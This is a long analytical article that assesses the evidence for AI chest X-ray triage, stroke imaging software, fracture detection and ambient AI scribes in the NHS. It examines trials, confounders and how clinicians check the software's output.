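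England's national pathway for lung cancer calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. UCLH's announcement compares the 172 same-day scans with the total of more than 93,000 X-rays, which exaggerates the failure because most of those patients did not need a CT. A fairer comparison is with the 2,766 scans done within 14 days, of which 6% took place on the same day and 17% within 72 hours. Prioritisation barely changed either figure, with 88 same-day scans on days when it was used and 84 on ordinary days.

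Under the original plan, described in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), staff might ask patients to wait while a radiographer checked the software's result, and send them for a CT that day if possible. In the trial itself, hospitals could do this on either kind of day but did not have to. The median time to the report was 34 hours, so most patients had gone home long before anyone read their X-ray. LungIMPACT therefore tested an alert sent to a busy department, and its results do not rule out a benefit from a service that acts on the alert at once.

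An earlier trial by some of the same researchers is some reason to think such a service would help. Radiographers working without AI reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight for a CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true effect could be much smaller. But if staff can do this without AI, the useful role for AI would be choosing which patients should wait in the department when there aren't enough radiographers to read every X-ray on the spot.

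LungIMPACT also provides little evidence about patients in other settings. It excluded X-rays from emergency departments and wards, where a collapsed lung may need treatment within the hour. The participating hospitals already reported half of their X-rays within two days. In a hospital with a three-week backlog, moving a suspicious X-ray to the front of the queue could save weeks, although reducing the backlog would help everyone.

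### When the software and the reader disagreed

The software and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30%). Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements. The rest concerned less serious findings, for which the researchers had limited the number of reviews.

The reviewers found nothing that needed action in 21,511 cases and recommended action in 4,994 (19%). Of these, 3,077 were for the GP to deal with, and 1,231 needed a CT for suspected lung cancer or a nodule. The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 6,750 cases needing action, which matches the detailed results only if it includes the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

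Most of the software's extra findings were false alarms. Among the X-rays with a disagreement, reviewers judged 1,306 of its nodule flags to be right and 5,783 to be wrong. Readers said they could dismiss most false flags quickly. However, some people with a flag that the reader did not act on had cancer. The researchers compared the software's overall result with the reader's for everyone who later had a diagnosis:

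| Software's result | Reader's report | Patients with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The 53 patients in the second row waited about 68 days longer for a diagnosis than those in the first. If they had been diagnosed as quickly, each would have saved far more time than the 13 hours that prioritisation saved. The researchers consider this group the most important to study next.

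The 53 cannot all be counted as cancers that the software found and a human missed, because "abnormal" meant any abnormality. The software might have flagged an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumour was invisible on the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made a mistake. They also thought of the comparison only after seeing the data.

These readers could already see the software's marks, so if some of the 53 flags did point to a tumour, a clinician rejected a correct flag, probably because the software had been wrong so often before. Sending everyone with a rejected flag for a CT would catch those patients, but it would also mean thousands of scans on people without cancer. The researchers suggest combining the flag with the patient's underlying risk to narrow down who is scanned. A 70-year-old smoker with a doubtful shadow might then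 have a CT, while a 30-year-old who has never smoked would not.

### Why the trial can't show whether AI finds missed cancers

In LungIMPACT, readers saw the software's box on both kinds of day, so it could have helped them notice small tumours they would otherwise have overlooked in either group. This would bring forward diagnoses equally in the two groups and leave no difference between them. The trial could therefore have missed a large benefit of this kind, or a large harm if readers had stopped looking carefully at unflagged X-rays.

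Woznitza and colleagues argue that comparing AI with no AI would probably not show a meaningful difference in the time to CT either. That may be right for the typical patient, but it is less convincing for a cancer that no one would have seen without AI, since the patient might not have had a CT for months. In their data, patients whose cancer was missed by both the software and the reader waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis.

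Most studies that compare readers with and without AI use old X-rays. In one that the paper summarises, AI raised radiologists' score from 0.71 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the software alone scored 0.96. In another, the radiologists' score rose only from 0.861 to 0.886. Researchers sometimes add extra abnormal images to these collections, and radiologists taking part in a study have no queue of patients waiting. Manufacturers' specifications also report high accuracy, but none of these figures measures how soon a patient got a diagnosis.

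### Reports from individual hospitals

At the Royal Surrey hospital, four radiographers report about 95% of some 40,000 chest X-rays a year, or roughly 9,500 each. According to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, the software sorts each image within 90 seconds, so staff can keep patients in the department and give those with serious findings more attention that day. Such immediate action was rare in LungIMPACT. The article comes from the radiographers' professional body and relies on accounts from staff who like the product. It is decent evidence that the arrangement can work, but not of how many days it saves.

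Woznitza and colleagues review published measurements from two other British services. At one Scottish site using a different product, the average time to treatment for lung cancer fell from 58 days to 51. But the service had also hired another radiologist, added administrative support and appointed someone to guide patients through the pathway. There were only 68 cancers, and the new arrangement cost an extra £3.59 per X-ray. Storey and colleagues studied a single trust, where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. That trust had also extensively redesigned its service, and the study relied on cancers suspected on CT, some of which may not have been cancer.

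Both results fit the explanation that patients benefit because staff act faster after the X-ray. If so, the extra staff and redesigned clinics may account for most of the benefit, and a hospital that bought only the software would gain less than it expected. The results fit equally well with the view that AI and redesign work best together, because each study made all its changes at once.

The government's example has a similar weakness. Doctors in Manchester diagnosed Peter Allinson with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and started his treatment within two weeks. But his GP had referred him urgently, so he would have been near the front of the queue anyway.

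### A trial that could settle the matter

A useful trial would separate the effect of the software from that of the changes that usually accompany it. Some hospitals would keep their ordinary service, some would add AI, some would guarantee a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and some would do both. Readers in the hospitals without AI would not see any flags. Comparing the four groups would show what the software adds with and without the CT guarantee.

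The researchers would need to follow everyone through the national cancer register for at least a year, including people with a normal report, to find the cancers that were missed. Stage at diagnosis should count for more than days saved, because a patient gains little from being diagnosed a week sooner if the treatment and its chances of success are the same.

Such a trial would have to be large. In LungIMPACT, the reader reported the X-ray as normal for 86 of the 558 patients with cancer (15%). If the share without AI would have been 20%, a trial would need about 900 cancers in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. At LungIMPACT's cancer rate, that means about 300,000 X-rays in total. Researchers would need more if they randomised whole hospitals, because patients at the same hospital resemble one another. GPs in England request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year, which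 is enough for a trial of this size.

Consent is a harder problem. LungIMPACT gave every reader the software partly because the researchers were not asking patients for individual consent. They put up notices instead, and only one person opted out. An ethics committee might object to withholding AI from some patients, but half of England's trusts didn't have it in June 2026. NHS England could choose at random which of the remaining trusts get it first, then compare them with those still waiting. This will get harder as more trusts start using the software, and under the government's timetable it will no longer be possible by 2029.

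## AI for stroke and fractures, used by clinicians outside radiology

A chest X-ray requested by a GP can wait a day or two to be read, because any treatment usually starts weeks later. In an emergency department, someone often has to choose a treatment for a suspected stroke or a swollen wrist before a radiologist has written a report. That person may be a stroke doctor, an emergency doctor or a nurse practitioner, and is often the first to see the AI's output. They probably need the AI's help more than a radiologist would, but they are less able to tell when it is wrong.

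### What the software measures in a stroke

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. Doctors can inject a drug that breaks up the clot (thrombolysis), but they must start within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. If the clot is in a large artery, a specialist may be able to pull it out with a device passed through the blood vessels (thrombectomy). Some patients can benefit from this up to 24 hours after they were last known to be well. The less common kind of stroke happens when a blood vessel bursts, and either treatment would then do harm.

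Three kinds of CT scan guide the decision, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024). The software analyses each of them:

| Scan | Question for the doctor | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT of the brain | Is this a clot or a bleed? | Signs of early damage and how far it extends |
| CT angiography, which shows the vessels | Is there a clot that thrombectomy could reach? | The location of a suspected blockage |
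| CT perfusion, which shows blood flow | Is there brain tissue left to save? | An estimate of which tissue is salvageable |

An emergency or stroke doctor may read the plain CT. The other two scans more usually go to a radiologist if one is available, often one with specialist training.

By August 2023, NICE's reviewers had found no suitable study comparing how well clinicians read these scans with and without the software. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* makes that comparison on a small scale. Twenty-one NHS clinicians read 20 cases twice, at least two weeks apart, using the software for half of them each time. With the software, they detected large clots more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence, but their diagnoses did not differ significantly from those they made without it. Half of the cases had a large clot, a far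 higher share than a hospital would see.

In one study that NICE considered, the software could not process 20 of 176 perfusion scans (11%), for reasons such as the patient moving.

### Sending the scan to a specialist

In England, only comprehensive stroke centres normally offer thrombectomy. Nearly three-quarters of patients first go to the nearest hospital that can give thrombolysis, which is usually a smaller primary stroke centre without specialist brain radiologists. A doctor there has to suspect a large clot, contact the comprehensive centre and send it the images. If the specialist at the comprehensive centre accepts the patient, an ambulance takes them there.

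The software shortens this process by giving both hospitals the images almost at once. Hospitals and companies told NICE that the NHS's own systems for sharing images worked poorly and would be expensive to upgrade. Stroke AI costs a hospital roughly £15,000 to £30,000 a year and provides both an analysis of the scan and a faster way to reach a human expert. NICE thought the image sharing could be a key source of the software's benefit.

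### Thrombectomy rates in English hospitals

*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), is the largest study of stroke AI in the NHS. It used national stroke audit data on 452,952 patients at 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals, 20 primary stroke centres and six comprehensive ones, introduced software from the Oxford company Brainomix for the study. The researchers compared them with the other 81 hospitals, before and after the software was introduced.

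| Share of stroke patients who had thrombectomy | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals in the evaluation | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Thrombectomy rates doubled at the evaluation hospitals, as NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports, but they were also rising elsewhere. The 26 evaluation hospitals carried out 751 thrombectomies in the later period, 375 more than in the earlier one. If their rate had risen only as it did elsewhere, they would still have done roughly 165 to 235 of those extra procedures, depending on whether the rise is measured in percentage points or proportionally. The software and anything else that set these hospitals apart would account for the remaining 140 to 210 or so.

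The comparison could also understate the effect. By the end of the later period, 56 of the 81 other hospitals (69%) had bought stroke AI, up from five. If the software works, it contributed to their improvement too.

The researchers also compared individual patients at the 26 hospitals after the software was introduced. Clinicians used it for 15,377 of the 28,670 patients. Of the patients for whom it was used, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, severity and other differences, the odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher with AI, or 29% higher under another method of adjustment. The association was much stronger at primary centres than at comprehensive ones, which would fit with the software helping most where specialists are scarce.

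This comparison is weaker than it looks because Nagaratnam and colleagues don't know why clinicians used the software for some patients and not others. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to it by hand, and they would have had more reason to do so if they already suspected a treatable clot. Patients whose doctors used the software did tend to have more severe strokes and to have been healthier beforehand.

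The thrombolysis figures suggest that this kind of selection was substantial. Patients whose scans went through the software were about twice as likely to get the drug (17.7% against 9.0%). If the software had caused that difference, the hospitals' overall thrombolysis rate should have risen, but it fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, with a similar fall at the other hospitals.

### What else could have raised the rate

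As with the chest X-ray tools, other improvements may have arrived with the software, such as staff knowing better which patients to transfer. Nagaratnam and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the software's effect from these improvements. The researchers also did not choose the hospitals at random, and a region that extended its thrombectomy service during those years would have treated more patients even without AI.

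Image sharing is the hardest of these to separate from the AI, because both come in the same product. Patients transferred for thrombectomy spent a median of 128 minutes at the first hospital with the software and 192 minutes without it. The 64-minute difference could have come from a doctor recognising the clot sooner or from a specialist opening the images sooner.

*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a Swedish study of the same software, leaves a similar question open. The median time from the first scan to the start of thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 after the software was introduced. All 970 patients had the procedure, so the study cannot show whether doctors overlooked anyone.

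There is less evidence on whether patients recovered better. In the English study, 47.1% of patients left hospital with little or no disability when AI was used, against 45.6% when it was not, and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. The study had six-month results for fewer than a quarter of patients. Four of the researchers, including the senior and corresponding author, work for Brainomix and hold share options, although the company did not carry out the analysis.

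The study is fairly good evidence that hospitals treated more patients after adopting the whole package, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI's reading of the scan contributed. Hospitals could test that by keeping the image sharing and turning off the software's analysis in randomly chosen months. Researchers can no longer make a comparison with hospitals in England that have no stroke AI, because every stroke centre there has had it since summer 2024.

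This distinction matters for oversight because, if most of the benefit comes from image sharing, stroke AI has succeeded mainly by getting a more expert person to look at the scan in time.

### NICE's guidance on fractures

NICE recommends that urgent care patients have a definitive radiology report on their X-ray before they go home. But the report can take days or weeks, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025).

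The guidance, published in January 2025, allows the NHS to use four products for two years while hospitals and companies collect evidence. They are Rayvolve and TechCare Alert for patients of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture for those aged two and over. A fifth product, qMSK, is for research only, because NICE found no study comparing clinicians with and without it.

NICE cites research in which clinicians missed fractures or diagnosed them late in around 3% to 10% of cases. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 3.7% to 8.7% for X-rays in emergency departments. It counts 2.1 million such X-rays a year in England, which would mean roughly 78,000 to 183,000 missed fractures. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the underlying studies date from 2001 to 2013 and a share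 of X-rays is easily confused with a share of fractures. For example, a trust that takes 3,000 of these X-rays a month might find 800 fractures. A 5% miss rate would mean 150 patients if it applied to the X-rays, but only 40 if it applied to the fractures.

In the studies NICE reviewed, clinicians generally found more fractures with AI and raised no more false alarms:

| Product | Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
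|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency doctors | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

The radiologists gained least, since they had few fractures left to find. The other readers did surprisingly badly without AI. Emergency doctors missed 39% of fractures, several times the rate that NICE gives for ordinary practice. The studies mostly used old X-rays, which readers interpreted without seeing the patient or the notes. In the BoneView study, AI helped doctors find a third of the fractures they would have missed. If a real department misses 6% of its fractures, the same improvement would find two more of every hundred, not 13.

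None of the studies took place in UK urgent care. NICE asked for evidence on how accurate the software is there, how it affects referrals to fracture clinics, whether using it changes treatment, and how often it fails. It also wanted to know whether staff using AI overlook conditions other than fractures. There is little evidence about children, older people and people with bone disease. The cost is also uncertain. Experts' estimates for connecting the software to a hospital's systems ranged from £1,200 to £120,000.

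### The first NHS trial

One British study, FRACT-AI, tested BoneView on old X-rays with 18 readers, from emergency nurse practitioners and physiotherapists to radiologists (*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*). These readers are much closer to the people who would use the software in the NHS, but a study of old X-rays can't show what happens to patients afterwards.

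The SAMURAI-Fracture trial, described by Novak and colleagues, should show whether the AI tool RBfracture reduces unnecessary contacts with the NHS, such as a fracture clinic appointment for a bone that wasn't broken or a return visit for a fracture that staff had missed. It began recruiting in January 2026 at four trusts in the Thames Valley and is meant to include 45,000 patients. Each site switches RBfracture on and off in alternate months for six months. The researchers hope to reduce the share of patients who have an unnecessary contact from 5.5% to 4.0%. The protocol came out in August 2026, before any results.

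The researchers call it the first randomised trial of fracture AI in emergency care anywhere. They include patients who do not opt out, partly on the grounds that the software does not alter the clinician's final decision. That is hard to reconcile with the trial's purpose, because the software can reduce unnecessary contacts for patients only if it changes some decisions.

### When the overseer is not the expert

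An emergency clinician can examine the patient, which provides evidence that a radiologist lacks. If RBfracture draws a box around a small bone in the wrist, a nurse practitioner can press on that spot to see whether it hurts. This checks the software without requiring great skill at reading X-rays. It works less well when the software misses a fracture, because the nurse has no box showing where to press. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* found that BoneView and RBfracture both performed worse on subtle injuries, which less experienced readers are also more likely to miss.

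The nurse also needs to know what to do if the wrist hurts but she can't see a fracture inside the AI's box. NICE wants hospitals to have clear rules for such disagreements. Treating the wrist as broken until a specialist has looked has few drawbacks, but it adds to the fracture clinic's work. NICE also suggests that clinicians interpret the X-ray before they look at the AI's result. The layout of the images can encourage this. At the Danish hospital in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, clinicians see the original X-rays first and scroll to the last page for the marked copy. The hospital cannot tell afterwards whether a clinician looked at that copy, which would make it difficult to check how well the oversight worked.

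NICE rates the clinical risk as low largely because a radiologist or reporting radiographer will still write the definitive report. But that report can arrive late, and a wrist fracture left for two weeks may need a different operation because the bone has started to heal. The report also helps only if someone acts on it. Mondaq's *Missed Fractures In A&E*, an article about bringing negligence claims, says that late reports and poor systems for recalling patients both featured in claims reviewed by NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the NHS in England.

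The reporter who later reads the image may see the same AI result. In SAMURAI-Fracture the reporters can see it, as they would in ordinary practice, and the researchers treat the reporters' reading as the correct answer. If the software misses a fracture and its negative result reassures both the nurse and the reporter, the trial will count that result as correct unless the patient comes back.

In an invented example, emergency staff without AI miss 50 of 1,000 fractures and the later report finds 45 of them, leaving five. With AI, staff miss only 35, but the reporters also see that the AI marked nothing on those images, and they find only 28, leaving seven. Fifteen more patients would get the right treatment on the day, but two more would go home with a fracture that nobody had found. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for minor fractures, though not for broken hips. A hospital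 could measure the AI's effect on reporters by having some of them read a random sample of X-rays without its marks.

In a stroke, the second check has to happen before treatment because a report the next morning may come too late. The specialist who opens the shared images does this check, but only for patients the first hospital refers. The specialist can turn down a transfer if the software wrongly suggests a clot, but may never see the scan if the software misses one and the local doctor is reassured. Clinical experts warned NICE about such missed patients, but most of the studies it reviewed included only people who had been treated, so they could not show how many were missed. NICE told hospitals to keep their existing arrangements for reporting scans, but a report can help a patient with an overlooked clot only if it arrives while thrombectomy is still possible.

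## AI scribes and the clinician's check of the note

A symptom that an AI scribe leaves out of a note is harder to recover than a fracture that software misses on an X-ray. Someone else can still find the fracture on the image, but the hospital or practice may delete the recording of the consultation once the clinician has approved the note. The clinician therefore has to check the draft soon after the consultation, which takes some of the time the scribe is supposed to save.

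### From the conversation to the record

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lets clinicians rely on implied rather than explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, provided they tell the patient about it at the start of the session. If the patient refuses, the clinician must write the note some other way. Under the guidance, clinicians should also explain what refusing might mean, such as less time to interact with the patient. This explanation is honest, but an anxious patient may take it as pressure to agree.

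After that, the note passes through several steps, each with its own kind of error:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A microphone picks up everyone in the room | It is too far away to catch a quiet remark |
| Speech recognition | Software turns the sound into a transcript | It mishears a drug, or credits a relative's words to the patient |
| Summary | A language model selects and rewrites what matters | It leaves out a symptom or adds a finding |
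| Template | The software arranges the summary under headings | A heading attracts text that nobody said |
| Coding | The software suggests standard codes for conditions | The code is wrong, and other systems rely on it |
| Review | The clinician corrects and approves the draft | The clinician overlooks an error |
| Entry in the record | The software files the note, or the clinician pastes it in | The note ends up in another patient's record |
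| Deletion | The organisation removes the recording and transcript | Nobody can check the note against them later |

Some errors arise before the software interprets any words. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern about "lossy compression", in which the tool shrinks the audio file by discarding sound it classes as unnecessary. If the word "not" is lost then, no later step can restore it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that products may also struggle with rapid speech, abbreviations, some accents and speech disorders. Patients with those accents or disorders could therefore get worse drafts, and their clinicians would have more to correct.

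The software has the most leeway when it writes the summary. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, selects what to keep from the transcript and rewrites it. It may leave out something important (an omission) or add something nobody said (a hallucination). Ben Jeeves, a chief clinical information officer, gives the example of a scribe recording a test result that nobody had discussed. The model can also misinterpret the context and record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

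The clinician must check every draft and correct it before it enters the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation from another language, someone who understands that language may need to check the draft too. Copying and pasting a note into the patient record is one way it can be filed under the wrong name, and products that connect directly to the record remove that step.

According to NHS England's companion guidance for information governance staff, an organisation can delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but destroys the best evidence of what people said, so a patient who disputes the note six months later may have nothing to support their account. The organisation should pause the deletion if the patient asks for a copy in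 time.

### An invented consultation

Suppose a 62-year-old woman goes to her GP with her husband. Her ankles have been swollen for three weeks, since she started taking amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that can cause swelling. Her husband mentions that he had a heart attack at 55. The GP presses her ankles and listens to her heart without saying anything, then explains that a blood clot would usually make only one leg swell. As she puts on her coat, the woman adds that she now has to sleep propped up on three pillows. That can be a sign of heart failure, so the GP orders a blood test as well as changing the tablet.

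The scribe's draft reads: "Ankle swelling for three weeks since starting amitriptyline. Heart attack aged 55. Chest clear. Possible clot in leg. Plan: change tablet, blood test, review in two weeks." It also suggests the code for a heart attack.

| In the draft | What really happened | What might alert the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Amitriptyline | She takes amlodipine | The list of medicines in her record |
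| Heart attack aged 55 | Her husband had it | Memory, or the absence of a heart attack from her record |
| Chest clear | The GP listened to her heart but not her lungs | Very little, because GPs write this phrase so often |
| Possible clot in leg | The GP was explaining why a clot was unlikely | Reading the sentence with some care |
| Nothing about pillows | She sleeps propped up on three | Memory alone |

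A GP who reads the draft carefully would probably correct the errors about the drug and the heart attack. The GP is more likely to miss "Chest clear", since it sounds like something they would have written. The omission of the pillows is the hardest error to notice because there is no wrong word on the screen. The nurse in the emergency department has the same problem when the software fails to mark a fracture.

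The omission could also do the most harm. The draft still makes sense without the pillows, as the plan includes a blood test, but a colleague who sees a borderline result the following week could not tell why the GP had been worried. The wrong code could cause trouble for much longer. If the GP accepts it, the woman's record will list a heart attack she never had, and any software that calculates her risk from coded data will count it.

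A GP who typed the note would not have confused the two drugs, but could easily have left out the pillows. The fair comparison for AI scribes' notes is with the notes that busy clinicians write themselves, which also contain mistakes.

### What the London study measured

The main NHS evaluation ran in London from May 2024 to April 2025 and tested a British product called Tortus. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results. The sites included hospitals, a GP practice, an emergency department, a mental health service for women around the time of birth, and the London Ambulance Service. The count of nine sites includes the GP practice twice because it took part in two stages, so there were eight separate sites.

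Frontline Digitisation, an NHS technology programme, funded the study, according to Hospital Management. The children's hospital had worked with the company since 2023, and one member of the evaluation team was also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI. The evaluators therefore had ties both to the product and to a national body that was promoting such products, though this does not make the results wrong.

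NHS England often quotes the study's 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians used the scribe in 17,452 encounters, but observers timed only 1,068 of them, or about 6%, and the headline figures on appointments come from those timed encounters. Ten clinicians at the GP practice accounted for another 7,727, with no observer in the room.

Those figures come from 104 clinicians at five sites. An observer sat in on each consultation and recorded on an app whether the clinician was giving the patient their full attention (talking, listening or examining) or doing something else, such as typing. Each clinician saw at least nine patients in the usual way and then at least nine with the scribe.

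| | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of the session spent directly with the patient | 70.0% | 86.5% |
| Median length of the session | 18.4 minutes | 16.9 minutes |

The rise in direct care is large, and it barely shrinks when the researchers adjust for differences such as whether an appointment was a first visit or a follow-up. Comparing each clinician with themselves prevents a few unusually quick doctors from distorting the result. But every clinician used the scribe second, so the study can't separate the scribe's effect from anything else that changed in between, including the clinician getting used to the observer. Choosing at random which clinics used the scribe would have dealt with this.

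The researchers also excluded clinicians who dropped out or did not follow the protocol. If some doctors gave up on the scribe because its drafts needed too much correction, their experience is missing from the table. The results therefore describe clinicians who kept using the scribe, and may be too optimistic for a hospital that gives it to everyone.

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (January 2026) described the result as "nearly a quarter more time with patients". The share of the session spent on direct care rose by nearly a quarter, from 70.0% to 86.5%, but the sessions themselves became shorter. Direct care rose from about 12.9 minutes (70.0% of 18.4) to about 14.6 (86.5% of 16.9), an increase of around 14%. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. An extra minute and three quarters of a doctor's full attention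 is still a worthwhile gain, and clinicians also reported less mental effort.

At the five observed sites, 92% of invited patients agreed to take part when the clinician was using the scribe, compared with 95% for ordinary consultations. Of the 89 recorded refusals in the scribe clinics, 30 were about the technology or data security and 17 about the observer. Most of the other patients who refused gave no reason. Participants signed a consent form, so the figures may not show how many patients would object in a ten-minute appointment after a quick announcement from their GP.

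### The claim of two or three minutes saved

In the same announcement, NHS England claimed that scribes could save clinicians "up to 2 or 3 minutes" for each consultation. It gave no source or method for this number. The Great Ormond Street team produced several estimates as it developed the study, and they vary a great deal:

| Setting | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 48 simulated consultations with actors | 3 minutes 13 seconds per consultation |
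| Outpatient clinics at Great Ormond Street, 11 clinicians | None |
| Five London sites, 104 clinicians | 1.5 minutes per session (difference in medians) |
| Emergency department | 6 minutes per documentation task |

The third row is the best guide to an ordinary appointment. The researchers also calculated the percentage change for each clinician and averaged the results, which gave a reduction of 5.9% (confidence interval 2.1% to 9.6%). That is about 1.1 minutes of an 18.4-minute session, and even the top of the range is less than two minutes. Some clinicians will have saved more, so "up to" is not strictly false, but a hospital that planned its clinics around saving three minutes would overestimate the typical saving.

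These figures also leave out much of the time clinicians may spend checking the draft. The analysis included only tasks that began while the patient was there. For a short period, observers also recorded what clinicians did after the patient had left, but the researchers excluded those tasks. Time spent reading and correcting the draft therefore counted only if the doctor started before the patient left.

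Leaving out this time doesn't necessarily overstate how much time a scribe saves, because doctors without one often finish typing after the patient has gone, and the timing missed that too. Suppose a GP spends four minutes typing each note, two during the appointment and two afterwards. With a scribe, the GP stops typing and spends a minute and a half checking the draft after the patient has left. This saves two and a half minutes, but an observer who stopped timing when the patient left would record a saving of two. If checking took three minutes, the observer would still record two, although the GP had saved only one.

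To measure the time saved properly, researchers would have to time the clinician's work until sign-off, including any notes left until the evening. They would also need to know how carefully the clinician checked each note. Clinicians can always save more time by reading less, and researchers who only timed the work would count that as a success.

The emergency department figures come closer to measuring the whole task. Documentation took about 12 minutes before the scribe and about six with it, saving 47 minutes a shift, enough for each member of staff to see one more patient. The York Health Economics Consortium scaled this up to all 11,055 full-time-equivalent A&E doctors in England. It estimated £658 million a year in extra clinical capacity and £176 million in reduced documentation time, assuming clinicians would spend 80% of the time saved on other patients.

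The two sums should not be added, because a doctor cannot both save a minute and use it to see another patient. The estimate of 9,259 extra A&E attendances a day also looks high. It amounts to 0.84 a day for every full-time-equivalent doctor, although doctors do not work every day. Each extra patient also needs a cubicle and perhaps a scan or a bed, and the scribe does not increase the supply of these.

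NHS England wants the time that AI scribes save to go to "other patients", as its announcement put it. This may make clinicians' checks of the notes worse. If a clinic adds one appointment to each session because scribes are quicker, the clinician has one more draft to check and no spare time to do it. Keeping some of the saved time for checking would make the scribe look less productive, but it would fit much better with what NHS England asks of clinicians.

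### How accurate the notes are

The London study did not measure how often the notes were wrong. The team had earlier tried to judge quality using a standard checklist for clinical letters. In simulated consultations, the share of notes rated good or very good rose from 43% to 100% with the scribe. In real clinics at Great Ormond Street, quality did not improve consistently. Agreement between assessors was poor, and the researchers worried that the assessors could recognise which documents the AI had written.

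For the main study, the team therefore dropped the scoring and asked clinicians about quality in surveys and interviews. Clinicians were more satisfied with the accuracy of their notes when they used the scribe. This is weak evidence about omissions, because a GP who didn't notice that the pillows were missing would still be satisfied with the note. Some clinicians in the earlier clinics had been frustrated that the product struggled with complex medical details and non-Western names, but those mistakes are easier to spot than omissions.

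The researchers understandably abandoned a measure that didn't work, so the study gives the NHS fairly precise figures on where clinicians direct their attention and almost none on whether the notes are right. HSSIB, the patient safety investigator, found the same imbalance more widely. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, which announces an investigation, it notes that national literature and activity have focused more on efficiency than on safety risks. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are mature enough to reveal emerging risks, so a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety.

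Suppliers could count how often clinicians change a draft if their software keeps both the draft and the final version. But as with overrides of other software, a low count may mean good drafts or careless checking. A high count is also ambiguous, because a doctor who changes every note may be correcting serious errors or may just dislike the style.

Audits of finished notes are more informative. Satya Raghuvanshi, a vice-president at the supplier Accurx, described one in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The company reviews a random sample of notes each month for accuracy and safety, and clinicians sign off every note. Raghuvanshi gave no results. An audit like this can find omissions only if the reviewers can compare the note with the recording or transcript. NHS England asks hospitals to collect monitoring data independently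 of the manufacturer.

A trust could measure how often approved notes contain serious errors without much difficulty. It could keep the recordings of about 750 randomly chosen consultations, tell the patients why, and have a second clinician compare each approved note with what people said. If 2% of the notes contained a serious error, a sample of that size would measure the rate to within about one percentage point. Checking the scribe's original drafts as well would show how many serious errors the first clinician had caught. The trust would also need to record some consultations in which the clinician typed the note, and check those notes in the same way, to judge whether 2% is good or bad.

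### Changing rules for scribes

NHS England's first guidance on scribes, published in April 2025, treated tools that wrote summaries as more than typing aids. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance*, this followed earlier MHRA advice that software counted as a medical device if it summarised consultations for the patient's record. Plain transcription, which a user can easily verify, probably did not count.

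Two months later, Alec Price-Forbes, England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS bodies advising caution about unregulated products. Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech* reports that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, then advised GPs to pause using scribes unless they had carried out data protection and safety checks. Scribes continued to spread among GPs after the letter.

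NHS England next tried to make compliant products easier to find. In October 2025 Price-Forbes announced a national registry of suppliers, which he called a "tactical response" to the use of scribes in the NHS, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* (2025). He said it would launch that week, but it opened on 16 January 2026, with 19 suppliers. NHS England now lists 30.

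Suppliers certify themselves for the registry by submitting their own evidence on areas such as clinical safety, data protection and real-world benefit in the NHS. NHS England checks that each submission is complete but does not endorse any product, so a listing does not prove that anyone independent has measured how many errors a scribe makes. Hospitals can assess the evidence themselves, and large trusts have specialist staff to do it. A GP practice may not have such staff, but it can ask its integrated care board for help.

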